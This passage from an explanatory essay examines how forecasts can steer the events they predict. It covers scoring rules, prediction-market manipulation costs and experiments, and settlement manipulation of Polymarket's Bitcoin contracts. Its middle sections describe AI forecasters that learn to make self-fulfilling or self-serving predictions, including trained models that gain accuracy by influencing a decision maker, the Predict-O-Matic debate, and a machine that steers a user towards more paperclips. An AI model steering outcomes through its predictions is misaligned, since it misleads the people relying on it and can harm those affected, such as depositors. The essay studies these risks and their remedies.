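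Nobody observes the resulting probability, only whether a run happened, but two outcomes are enough to estimate the squared error. Suppose two similar banks respond independently to the same published forecast *p*, and let *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> be 1 for a run and 0 for none. The product (*y*<sub>1</sub> − *p*)(*y*<sub>2</sub> − *p*) then averages exactly (*f*(*p*) − *p*)². If the owner deducts this product from the editor's pay, the editor loses an average of 0.003 by printing 100% and an average of zero by printing any of the three correct forecasts.

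The method needs more than one outcome, so it doesn't work for a presidential election, which happens once. It also fits banks poorly, because a run on one often starts a run on another, so the two outcomes are not independent. The method also leaves the editor with no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open, since the editor now earns the same from 10%, 60% and 90%.

### Making forecasters compete

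Comparing two forecasters is another way to cancel the reward for predictability. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Under the quadratic rule, a lone forecaster does best by predicting exactly 70% for these patients. They then get no extra care, and she expects to score 0.74. If she predicted anything higher, they would get the care and most would survive, but she would expect to score at most 0.18.

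The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score only the forecast for the option it chooses. A forecaster who reports honestly would then expect a score of 0.68 if the patients get extra care and 0.82 if they don't, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%. She therefore has a reason to tell the truth about untreated patients but claim that even more would die with extra care.

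Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each one her own score minus the average score of the others. The unit judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose one of two forecasters says that 95% of patients would die with extra care, and the other truthfully says 20%. The unit relies on the 20% forecast and gives the care. The liar's expected score is −0.445 and the honest forecaster's is 0.68, so the liar loses 1.125 on average and the honest forecaster gains the same amount. If both are honest, each receives zero whichever option the unit chooses, so neither can gain by steering the choice.

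Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the unit chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. He also proves that, among rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. In a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, he trained models to maximise their own accuracy, including accuracy gained by influencing the choice. Their predictions became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions. Models trained on the zero-sum score improved on both measures, and the simulated decision maker did better with them.

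The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. A forecaster who knows more than her rivals expects to beat them by more on some options than on others, so she may again care which option the unit chooses. Hudson regards this as the main gap in the theory, although his simulations with slightly different predictions did not produce dishonesty. Two forecasters could also collude. Their payments always add up to zero, so if both want the patients to go without care, they can tell the same lie without losing money.

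The scheme also needs somebody who chooses among well-defined options. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about restaurants without specifying the dishes. A forecaster could still influence what the diner orders, for instance by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal so that he picks something cheap. A bank run fits the scheme even less well, because thousands of depositors decide separately and none has agreed to follow a rule for reading the forecasts.

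### Forecasters who do not optimise their influence

All these remedies change what the forecaster earns, but Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing how she looks for a better forecast. She can forecast repeatedly, as the newspaper did earlier, each time treating the probability that resulted from her last forecast as fixed. This removes the term with *G*′ from the formula for how her score changes, leaving only the term that pulls her towards accuracy. Engineers can train an AI system in the same way, by adjusting its predictions as if they had no effect on the outcomes in its training data.

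A market can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. The editor gains from a false forecast because he alone sets the number. A trader with a thousandth of the market's money can hardly move the price, so she gains little by steering the event and takes its probability as given when she trades. In a model described by Oesterheld and colleagues, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point when every trader is small. The model doesn't cover a trader large enough to move the price alone.

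Neither method ensures a good fixed point, so the forecast may still settle near 90% and ruin the bank, even though nobody gains by steering it.

The incentive may also be hard to keep out. Hudson lists several ways it could return in an AI system whose designers never intended it. The system might learn to search for high-scoring predictions, or it might learn from historical data and then behave differently once its predictions affect events. Competition can also bring the incentive back. If a company tries a hundred forecasting programs on banks like this one and keeps whichever scores best, it will tend to keep one that predicts runs with certainty, even if no program was trained to seek influence.

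### Whether a predictor needs to know about itself

A forecaster can steer events on purpose only if it knows that it is making forecasts and that people respond to them. The debate over whether a machine without this knowledge would be safe began with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski. The Predict-O-Matic is a machine that learns to make accurate predictions by something like the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, and the story explores whether its predictions would become self-fulfilling. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* collects this and many other posts from that online forum.

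Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default they wouldn't. He compares the machine with a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for a different column that would remain true after people read it. That search is an extra step that ordinary prediction software doesn't include. The machine's model of the world may include a box called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine treats that box like any other object. It also can't use its own answer as evidence, because it hasn't produced the answer yet.

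Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A machine that has learned how it makes predictions, and has also learned about a box that predicts in the same way, could save space by using one description for both, and would then in effect have recognised itself. John_Maxwell replied that a machine doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains.

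Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on the training data. If engineers train the machine on a fixed set of past events, its predictions can't affect the outcomes it is tested on, and he agreed that it would probably remain unaware of itself. If they let it predict the future and then adjust it according to what happens, training will favour versions whose predictions come true, even when the predictions themselves cause the outcomes. John_Maxwell accepted this for training by reward but said he had meant ordinary training on fixed data. This narrows their disagreement considerably, though a forecasting system that people use every day and update regularly looks more like Finnveden's second case.

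Another commenter, Bunthut, showed that a crude self-description, such as "the box on the desk", can be enough, even if the machine has not identified itself as that box. Suppose the machine has learned that the box always makes self-fulfilling predictions that lead to more paperclips. Someone asks the machine how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well he protects them, which depends on what the box tells him. The machine calculates that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because he would then keep more records on paper and need more paperclips. It gives that number, which is correct.

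In Vanessa Kosoy's example, a machine that needs no description of itself repeatedly predicts either A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates A's frequency from past rounds, as if that frequency were fixed, and predicts A that often. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A happens in 49.5% of rounds, so it lowers its estimate slightly and A becomes rarer. If each revision set the estimate to the long-run frequency that the previous estimate produced, the estimate would halve after about 69 revisions. Kosoy argues that the machine ends up predicting B every time.

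Her machine has no preference for B and no information that its predictions affect anything. On the view that manipulation requires a gain from steering the outcome, it isn't manipulating anything. But if B is a bank run, that classification doesn't reduce the harm to depositors.

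## What it costs to move a price and how long the move lasts

An editor can change a published forecast by typing a different number, but someone who wants to change a market price has to trade. Estimates of what that costs differ widely, partly because they measure different things. An estimate may count all the money the manipulator pays for contracts, or only what he expects to lose on them, which is less because the contracts may pay out. It may also count what he loses by keeping the price where he wants it while others trade against him, which depends on how fast the other traders respond.

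### What the money buys

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe a simple automated market maker that makes these costs easy to calculate. It holds *y* of the usual contracts on the event, called "yes" contracts, and *n* "no" contracts, which pay 1 dollar if the event doesn't happen. The price of a yes contract is *n*/(*n* + *y*). When a trader spends *x* dollars on yes contracts, the market maker adds *x* contracts of each kind to its reserves and then gives the trader *q* yes contracts, so that the product of the two reserves stays the same:

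$$(y+x-q)(n+x) = yn$$

Suppose the reserves start at 1,000 each, so the price is 50 cents, and 50% is the right probability. To raise the price to 55 cents, a manipulator pays 105.50 dollars. The no reserve rises to 1,105.5, so the yes reserve must fall to about 904.5, and he receives 201 yes contracts. On average these will pay 100.50 dollars, so he expects to lose about 5 dollars. But he loses the full 105.50 dollars if the event doesn't happen, so he must be able to afford that.

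The expected loss of 5 dollars assumes that he keeps the contracts until they pay out. If he sells them back to the market maker before anyone else trades, he recovers the full 105.50 dollars, so displaying the false price costs him only any fees. If other traders have already brought the price back to 50 cents, selling his 201 contracts pushes it down to 45 cents and earns him only 95.50 dollars, a loss of 10 dollars.

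### Why small pushes are cheap

Hanson's logarithmic market maker gives a general formula for the expected loss. Its sponsor chooses a number *b*, which sets how much trading it takes to move the price. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, derives the sponsor's loss as *b* times the logarithm of the final price of the outcome that occurs divided by its starting price. If only one person has traded, the sponsor's loss is that person's gain. A manipulator who moves the price from *r* to *p* therefore gains *b* ln(*p*/*r*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)) if it doesn't, where a negative gain is a loss. If *r* was the right probability, his expected loss is

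$$b\left[r\ln\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}\right] \approx \frac{b\,(p-r)^2}{2r(1-r)}$$

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The approximation on the right, which works for small pushes, grows with the square of the push because a larger push requires more contracts and a higher average price for each. In the example above, moving the price by 5 points takes 201 contracts, bought for an average of 2.5 cents more than they are worth. Moving it by 10 points takes about twice as many contracts at about twice the overpayment per contract.

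The table compares pushes from a correct price of 50 cents. The last column uses a logarithmic market maker with *b* equal to 1,000, which behaves almost identically for small pushes.

| New price | Money paid | Contracts bought | Expected loss | Expected loss, logarithmic market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | $105.50 | 201 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 60 cents | $224.70 | 408 | $20.60 | $20.40 |
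| 70 cents | $527.50 | 873 | $91.10 | $87.20 |
| 90 cents | $2,000.00 | 2,667 | $666.70 | $510.80 |

A manipulator can pay less to move a price and still expect to lose more. With the same logarithmic market maker, raising a correct price of 5 cents to 10 costs about 54 dollars, roughly half as much as raising a correct price of 50 cents to 55. But the expected loss is 16.70 dollars for the first move and 5 dollars for the second, because in the first the manipulator pays up to twice what each contract is worth.

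A sponsor can make the price harder to move by choosing a larger *b*, but this puts more of the sponsor's money at risk. If the price starts at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* ln 2, or 693 dollars when *b* is 1,000. Multiplying *b* by ten makes every push ten times as expensive and the sponsor's maximum loss ten times as large.

### Holding the price against other traders

In an order book, the cost depends on other people's offers. *When Predictions Become News* estimates that raising the Kalshi price of JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents on one December afternoon would have taken a little over $30,000, enough to buy every contract on offer in that range. The same move would have cost $44 with Hanson's market maker and *b* at 1,000. If 30 cents was the right price, the Kalshi buyer would have overpaid by at most 3 cents a contract, for an expected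 loss of less than $3,000. According to the essay, moving the price would have been much cheaper in Kalshi's market on the 2028 Ohio Senate race, where there were few offers.

The $30,000 would have kept the price at 33 cents only briefly because, according to the essay, other traders would probably push it straight back down. To hold it there, the manipulator would have to buy every contract offered at 33 cents or less. Suppose people who think 30 cents is right sell him 50,000 contracts a day at 33 cents. He then needs another $16,500 a day and expects to lose $1,500 of it. Over a month, he would spend $495,000 and expect to lose $45,000, much more than for the first push. He can't work out this cost in advance from the order book, because it lists only offers already made.

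The same thing happens with an automated market maker. If traders bring the price from 55 cents back to 50, the manipulator must spend another 105.50 dollars to push it back to 55 and expects to lose another 5 dollars, which the traders who corrected the price expect to gain. If they bring it only halfway back, he expects to lose about 3.80 dollars restoring it, because the second half of a push costs more than the first. A false price is cheap to maintain if traders rarely correct it, and experiments can measure how often they do.

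### Attacks that faded within hours or days

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) concluded from the evidence then available that attempts to manipulate prices had little visible effect on them except for a short time. One of the earliest field experiments was at racetracks, where winning bettors share the money everyone has bet. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 and later cancelled them. He compared each horse he had bet on with another with similar odds. The bets visibly changed the odds and drew slightly more money to those horses, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Some bettors, but not all, seem to have treated the bets as information.

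Racetrack bettors had good reason to ignore early bets. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that someone with inside information about a horse would wait until the last moment to bet, because each additional bet on that horse reduces the payout to everyone who backed it. Buyers of an election contract fix their payout when they trade, so an early purchase is more believable as a sign of inside information.

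Rhode and Strumpf studied two sudden falls in the price of George W. Bush's re-election contract on TradeSports, a Dublin exchange. On 15 October 2004 the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes, with a brief recovery on the way down. TradeSports confirmed that one investor's trades had caused the fall. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. On 13 September it had fallen 13 points in fourteen minutes, and that effect lasted about 45 minutes longer.

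The October trades required about $20,000. If the investor had bought the contracts back immediately, he would have lost more than a tenth of it. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported the episode, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost about $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf therefore say the attack may have succeeded if its purpose was publicity. The investor's purpose is unknown, although some commentators suspected he was trying to help John Kerry.

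Rhode and Strumpf also looked for older attacks in New York's election betting markets from 1880 to 1944. Political parties openly took part in these markets, and newspapers often accused them of manipulation. In 1900 Richard Croker, a leader of Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic organisation, made widely reported bets on William Jennings Bryan that went against his own preferences. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of manipulation in the newspapers. In 19 of these, the accusers claimed that people had placed real bets to distort the odds. The others concerned sham bets between associates or offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted, and those tricks had little or no effect on prices.

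In presidential races, the price of the Democrat fell by about 2 cents on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 cents during alleged Democratic attacks and fell sharply two days later. When Rhode and Strumpf included races for governor and mayor, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged Democratic attacks, which suggests that the effects lasted longer in those races. But an accusation does not prove an attack took place, and Rhode and Strumpf could not rule out that real news had moved some of these prices.

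Their most controlled evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made eleven planned trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to buy. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the presidential markets. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to last.

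On average, the trades raised the price of the chosen contracts by 4% within half an hour. Other traders had undone half of this increase within two hours and all of it within twelve. Iowa had two kinds of presidential contract, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's vote share. When the experimenter traded in only one, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that traders didn't mistake his trades for news. When he traded in both, as someone with real information probably would, prices stayed about 2% higher for roughly a day.

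### Pushes that lasted for two months

Rasooly and Rozzi reached a different conclusion with many more markets. Their experiment ran on Manifold, a website where users create prediction markets and trade in them through an automated market maker much like the one described above. Its currency, Mana, could not be exchanged for cash, but users could donate it to charity at a rate of 100 Mana to the dollar. Their preregistered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023), excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and markets that cost at least 200 Mana to move by 5 points, so each push cost less than 2 dollars.

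From December 2023 to April 2024, researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 in another, and did not trade in the third. This created a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which would have disappeared if other traders had fully reversed the changes.

The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Traders had undone a quarter of the original push after the first week, but less than half after two months. The 60-day estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 3 to 8 points. Excluding the 46 markets that had settled by then raises the estimate to 5.9 points.

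Rasooly and Rozzi then compared different kinds of market. The table gives the gap after one week. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature | Gap in markets with the feature | Gap in other markets | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.10 |
| Some trading in the day before the push | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.04 |
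| Higher total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.19 |
| More comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.07 |
| More traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.06 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so the table does not prove that attracting more traders would make a market harder to manipulate. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, other people reversed 37% of the push in a week, compared with 25% across all markets.

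The effects may have lasted because Manifold users were not trading for cash. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this explanation when the site introduced markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the two researchers moved prices by 4 points in 110 of these markets, up in some and down in the others. The average trade cost $15.72, and the largest cost $175. For an average trade in a market correctly priced at 50 cents, the expected loss would be about 60 cents.

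The 8-point gap shrank over the next six days, but prices stayed higher in the markets the experimenters had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Prices seemed to correct faster than in the first experiment, although the sample was too small to be sure. Much of the apparent difference may be due to how active the markets were. Among markets with recent trading, users reversed 43% of the push in Sweepcash and 51% in Mana, so paying traders in something close to real money did not remove the effect.

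### Why the studies disagree

Even traders who know that a price is wrong may correct only part of the error. In the earlier example, the manipulator holds 201 extra yes contracts. The price can return to 50 cents only if other traders take the opposite side of those contracts. But at 50 cents they would expect no profit for taking on the extra risk, so they do it only if the price stays somewhat too high.

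Rasooly and Rozzi simulated price manipulation in a market of eleven risk-averse traders, each with 100 units of money, whose estimates of the event's probability were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After a manipulator pushed the price from 50 to 55 cents, it settled near 53. With more traders, the price recovered faster and further because they had more money to bet against the manipulator. The price was also harder to move when the traders had all believed beforehand that the probability was 50%.

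The error lasted longer when traders learned from the price. In the simulations, traders could revise their beliefs to a weighted average of their own opinion and the market price. If they gave the price all the weight, it did not recover, because everyone believed the manipulated price. This could explain why pushes faded faster when the same question was also on Metaculus, where traders could find another estimate. Traders in presidential election markets can also check polls and news coverage, but the price of an obscure Manifold question may be its only public estimate.

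Smart and colleagues give a formula for how far one of their whales, a rich trader with a mistaken valuation, can move the price. In their model, each person's order is proportional to her money multiplied by the difference between her valuation and the price. Buying and selling balance when the price equals the average valuation weighted by money. If the other traders are right on average, the error is

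$$m-\eta = \rho\,(W-\eta)$$

where *m* is the price, *η* is the right price, *W* is the rich trader's valuation and *ρ* is his share of the money in the market. A trader with 30% of the money who values a 50-cent contract at 70 cents raises its price to 56. If the others give equal weight to the market price and their own information, the same calculation gives a price of about 59 cents.

In the simulations by Smart and colleagues, a trader whose valuation was about 10 cents too high needed around 40% of the market's money to cause an error they considered meaningful. A manipulator may need less, because that trader stops buying when the price reaches his mistaken valuation, while a manipulator may keep buying at prices he knows are too high. If a manipulator trades as though the event were certain, the formula implies that 10% of the money is enough to raise a 50-cent price by 5 cents, though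 it is only approximate for valuations so far from the price. In the simulations, copying the price noticeably slowed the recovery only when the copying was extreme.

The size of the push may also explain why the October 2004 attack faded in minutes while many 5-point pushes on Manifold lasted for weeks. A presidential candidate's chances rarely fall by 44 points in three minutes without any news, so traders had reason to suspect a mistake. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted partly because the new prices looked plausible. Traders also earn more by correcting larger errors. With Hanson's market maker, a trader who brought a price back from 10 cents to a correct 54 would earn about 120 times as much as one who brought it back from 55 to a correct 50. On Manifold, the traders who corrected a 2-dollar push near 50 cents could expect to share a profit of about 10 cents.

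This is a problem for Hanson's argument that a manipulator's losses pay other people to make the price more accurate. A manipulator loses so little on a small push that nobody has much reason to research the question, even if a reader would care whether the price was 50 cents or 55.

Some of the disagreement may be statistical. The Iowa study had only eleven trades, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. If prices in Iowa varied as much over a week as they did on Manifold, the average effect of eleven trades would have had a standard error of about 1.6 cents. The trades in contracts on the winner initially moved the price by about 2.5 cents. With that standard error, Rhode and Strumpf could not reliably have detected it if 1 cent of that movement had lasted. This doesn't weaken their finding that most of the movement disappeared within a day, but eleven trades are too few to show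 that all of it did.

One result from Iowa also conflicts with the idea that larger markets always recover faster. Trades in the second half of the experiment, when the markets were larger, raised prices by 8% at first. This increase took a full day to disappear, and about half of it remained after five hours. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that traders who joined late in the campaign may have been less experienced, but they had too few trades to test this.

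### What remains unmeasured in large markets

Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in markets with large sums at stake. Other traders would need more money to reverse it, and they might assume that anyone making such an expensive trade knew something they didn't. But large markets also attract more traders, and in the Manifold experiment prices tended to recover faster in markets with more traders. It isn't known which effect is stronger. Moving 110 markets as deep as Kalshi's Vance market by 3 cents each would take about $3.3 million up front, though most of it would probably be recovered, and few markets are that large.

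The best-known large trades don't show how long the effect of manipulation lasts. A French trader bet about $45 million on Trump through Polymarket in 2024, and the price rose for a time. But he had paid for his own polls, so his trades, unlike random ones, may have reflected real information. If they did, there is no reason to expect the price to have returned to its old level.

Researchers now have much more data on ordinary trading. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) contains 1.2 billion trades in 1.3 million markets between November 2022 and April 2026, so they can follow prices after thousands of large purchases and measure how often the increase disappears. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) compares Polymarket's public order feed with the transactions recorded on its blockchain, and shows that guesses from the feed about whether a trade was a purchase or a sale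 were right only about 59% of the time. Anyone relying on those guesses would confuse many upward pushes with downward ones.

According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), trades of more than 10,000 contracts made up only 0.15% of trades on Kalshi but about 15% of the contracts traded. In Kalshi's political markets, prices tended to be further from the truth when positions were larger, a pattern that was much weaker on Polymarket. This doesn't show that large traders caused the errors, because they may have bought when prices were already wrong and they saw a chance to profit.

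The cost of holding a false price is harder to estimate from these studies than the cost of creating one. Rhode and Strumpf backed up their Iowa trades with small standing orders but did not keep restoring the price. Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market, though they think repeated trades of varying sizes would have had a larger effect and looked less suspicious. A campaign that wanted to look strong for a month would probably trade this way, and its costs would depend on whether other traders came to believe the price or kept selling at it.

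## Changing the event or its measurement

A campaign that tries to keep a false price up for a month has to keep buying from better-informed traders. A large depositor who buys contracts on a bank's closure can instead withdraw his money, which makes closure more likely. A price that was too high when he bought may then be about right by the end. Traders who bet against him lose money if the bank closes, even if they have read its accounts correctly.

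Suppose he has pushed the price to 40 cents when the accounts justify 30, as in the earlier example, and his withdrawal will raise the chance of closure to 50%. A trader who sells to him expects to gain 10 cents per contract, but on average she will lose 10. Her sale also gives him more contracts, which gives him more reason to withdraw. Hanson argues that people who trade against a manipulator make money by correcting the price, but here their losses help fund his profit from the bank's closure.

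### When interference pays

Someone who already holds contracts on an event gains by interfering with it if

$$N\,\Delta q > c + hF$$

*N* is the number of contracts he holds, and Δ*q* is how much the act raises the chance that they pay. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the act, *h* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish him, and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose the depositor holds 10,000 contracts. Raising the chance of closure from 30% to 50% makes them worth $2,000 more on average. The withdrawal costs him $400 in lost interest, and a 5% chance of a $20,000 fine adds an expected $1,000. He therefore gains $600 on average. With fewer than 7,000 contracts, he would lose money on average by withdrawing.

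To profit from the whole plan, he must also buy before other traders expect him to withdraw. If they already expect it, he pays 50 cents per contract, which is all each will be worth after he withdraws, and he loses 1,400 dollars overall. Secrecy therefore matters more to him than to Hanson and Oprea's manipulator, who can still move the price when others know he exists. A busy market also helps him because he can buy 10,000 contracts without moving the price much, although it makes a false price expensive to maintain.

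The condition is easiest to meet when one person controls the outcome. If that person can raise the chance of an outcome from 10% to 100% by staying at home, a few hundred contracts may be enough to meet the condition.

### Employees who bet on their own projects

Only someone who can also affect the event can counteract a manipulator of this kind. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied a market in which every trader can affect the event. The traders are employees of a company, betting on whether a project will finish on time. Each can work to help the project or to delay it, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Optimists bet on success and pessimists on failure, and all of them then have a reason to work toward the outcome they bet on.

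In the model, each employee keeps adding effort until

$$c'(m_i) = \frac{\pi_i - p}{A_i}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the employee's effort, which is negative if it harms the project, and *c*′ is the cost of slightly more effort. *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of success the employee estimates after seeing the price, *p* is the price, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the employee's aversion to risk. An employee who agrees with the price holds no contracts and makes no effort to help or harm the project. The further an employee's estimate is from the price, the more contracts they hold and the more effort they put into helping or harming the project.

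These efforts mostly cancel out. Suppose the price is 20 cents and two equally cautious employees put the chance of success at 33% and 11%. The optimist's estimate is 13 points above the price and the pessimist's is 9 points below it. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the optimist puts in about one and a half times as much effort as the pessimist, and about four fifths of their combined effort cancels out. The company loses the work they could have done instead and gains nothing from the effort that cancels out.

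At a price of 80 cents the positions reverse, and the pessimist pushes harder. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when two traders are equally cautious, their combined effect always moves the project's chance of success towards 50%, but never past it. Such a market would slightly help projects that look likely to fail and slightly harm those that look likely to succeed.

The model assumes that harming a project is as easy for an employee as helping it. In many workplaces harm is probably easier, since one person who stops answering emails can delay a launch that ten people are trying to speed up. But employers punish sabotage and reward help, which discourages harm. Ottaviani and Sørensen had no data on real companies, so their result shows the direction of the incentives but not how much employees respond to them.

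In the model, the price is a sound estimate of the project's chance of success, including the effect of everyone's interference. This result assumes that traders' appetite for risk doesn't change with their wealth, and Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased in more general cases. Even when the price is sound, a manager can't treat the market as a passive measure, because opening it changes the project's chance of success.

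### Payments that do not reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, asked whether a sponsor could pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to do damage. They worried that a market on a terrorist attack might encourage terrorism and a company's market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They call a payment rule "principal-aligned" if it never rewards a forecaster for an action that the sponsor, or principal, would not want.

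The quadratic score from the beginning does not qualify. An employee who forecasts a 10% chance of an on-time launch scores 0.98 if the launch is late and −0.62 if it is on time, so she has a reason to delay it. The sponsor can fix this by adding 2 points for an on-time launch, whatever she forecast. She then scores 1.38 if the launch is on time and 0.98 if it is late. Because the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, an honest forecast still gives her the highest expected score. With a bonus of this size, no forecast scores higher for a late launch than for an on-time one.

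The sponsor has to pay that bonus to everyone who might cause a delay. Ten employees would need 20 points in total, whereas the cost of Hanson's market doesn't grow with the number of participants. Shi and colleagues prove, roughly, that with *n* participants, any mechanism with this protection must in the worst case cost on the order of *n* times as much as one without it. They found a similar result when they allowed for uncertainty about what the sponsor wants and limits on what participants can do.

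*Joint Scoring Rules*, discussed earlier, dealt with a different problem, in which forecasters steer the sponsor's choice. Under principal-aligned rules, the danger comes from the forecasters' own actions. The sponsor makes no choice and only pays according to what happens, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out.

These rules need a sponsor who is willing to lose money, and a public exchange usually has none. Its traders win money from each other, so a contract that pays one trader if an event happens pays another if it doesn't. An exchange can't remove the incentive to interfere, but it can avoid contracts on events that its traders could easily change.

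### Moving Bitcoin to win a bet

A study by Dai and colleagues, published in June 2026 and revised that November, provides well-measured evidence of settlement manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract. Until August 2026, the contract paid $1 if a single reading of Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes was at least as high as a reading at the start. The readings came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues measured trading on Binance, the largest of these exchanges, because its price stays very close to Chainlink's.

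Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared the eight weeks after the launch with the period from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts began trading. They divided each five minutes into ten-second intervals and measured the gap between Bitcoin purchases and sales, in either direction, in each interval. After the launch, the gap in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was about 50% larger than before.

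Other changes in Bitcoin trading could have happened at the same time, so Dai and colleagues also looked at when the bursts occurred. In about 6% of the five-minute periods, the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small move in Bitcoin could still decide it. The increase in the last ten seconds was about 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others. Within ten seconds after the close, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its final move in these periods and a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

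Dai and colleagues then classed a period as manipulated if its final burst, relative to its own ordinary trading, was among the largest tenth. These 1,613 of the 16,073 periods fell more often than the others at weekends and overnight, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price. In about half of them, the burst went against the side that Polymarket's traders favoured. The table shows how often the underdog won in those cases and in normal periods. The last two columns make the same comparison for periods after Polymarket changed the settlement rule.

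| Favourite's chance shortly before the close | Underdog won, normal periods, February–April | Underdog won, late push in its favour, February–April | Underdog won, normal periods, August–October | Underdog won, late push in its favour, August–October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
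| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

In the bottom row, underdogs with less than a 10% chance normally won 1% of the time, but they won 34% of the time when someone pushed Bitcoin's price in their favor in the last ten seconds.

That figure shows that late trades could decide the payout, but not why people made them. A large late purchase raises Bitcoin's price whether the buyer holds a Polymarket contract, has heard some news or is in a hurry. The evidence about motive comes from the timing of the bursts, their concentration in close contests and the way the price moved back afterwards.

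The sums involved make the motive plausible. In the periods classed as manipulated, the typical imbalance in an ordinary ten seconds was about $18,000. The smallest burst that Dai and colleagues counted was 16 times as large, which would be about $290,000. Suppose a trader buys that much Bitcoin and loses 0.1% when he sells it, fees included. The push costs him about $290. If it raises his chance of winning by 33 percentage points, the expected gain on fewer than 900 contracts covers that cost, and about 105,000 contracts trade in a typical five minutes.

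### Whether the late traders were hedging

Late Bitcoin trades could be innocent hedging. Suppose a dealer on Polymarket has sold many contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises. She loses money if it does rise, so she may buy Bitcoin to offset the loss. Her purchases could push up the price even though she isn't trying to change the outcome.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that hedging caused the bursts. First, people also made large pushes when bets were nearly decided, and about a third of those against the favourite succeeded. Dealers had almost nothing to hedge in those periods, because a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the contract's value when one side has a 95% chance with ten seconds left. Second, dealers built up their positions steadily over the five minutes, so their hedges should have built up steadily too. Instead, net Bitcoin buying was still close to zero after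 215 seconds, and a burst arrived in the last ten seconds.

A dealer could leave all her hedging until the end, and in close contests she would have risk to hedge. So hedging may explain some of the bursts, but it doesn't easily explain the ones that overturned near-certain bets.

### Who made the money

Because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, Dai and colleagues could calculate each account's profit. They labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the manipulated periods and made a total of at least 2,000 dollars in them. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 met both criteria. These accounts made the 8.2 million dollars mentioned earlier and roughly broke even in the other periods. In the manipulated periods, retail traders lost 7.6 million dollars and dealers lost 0.6 million.

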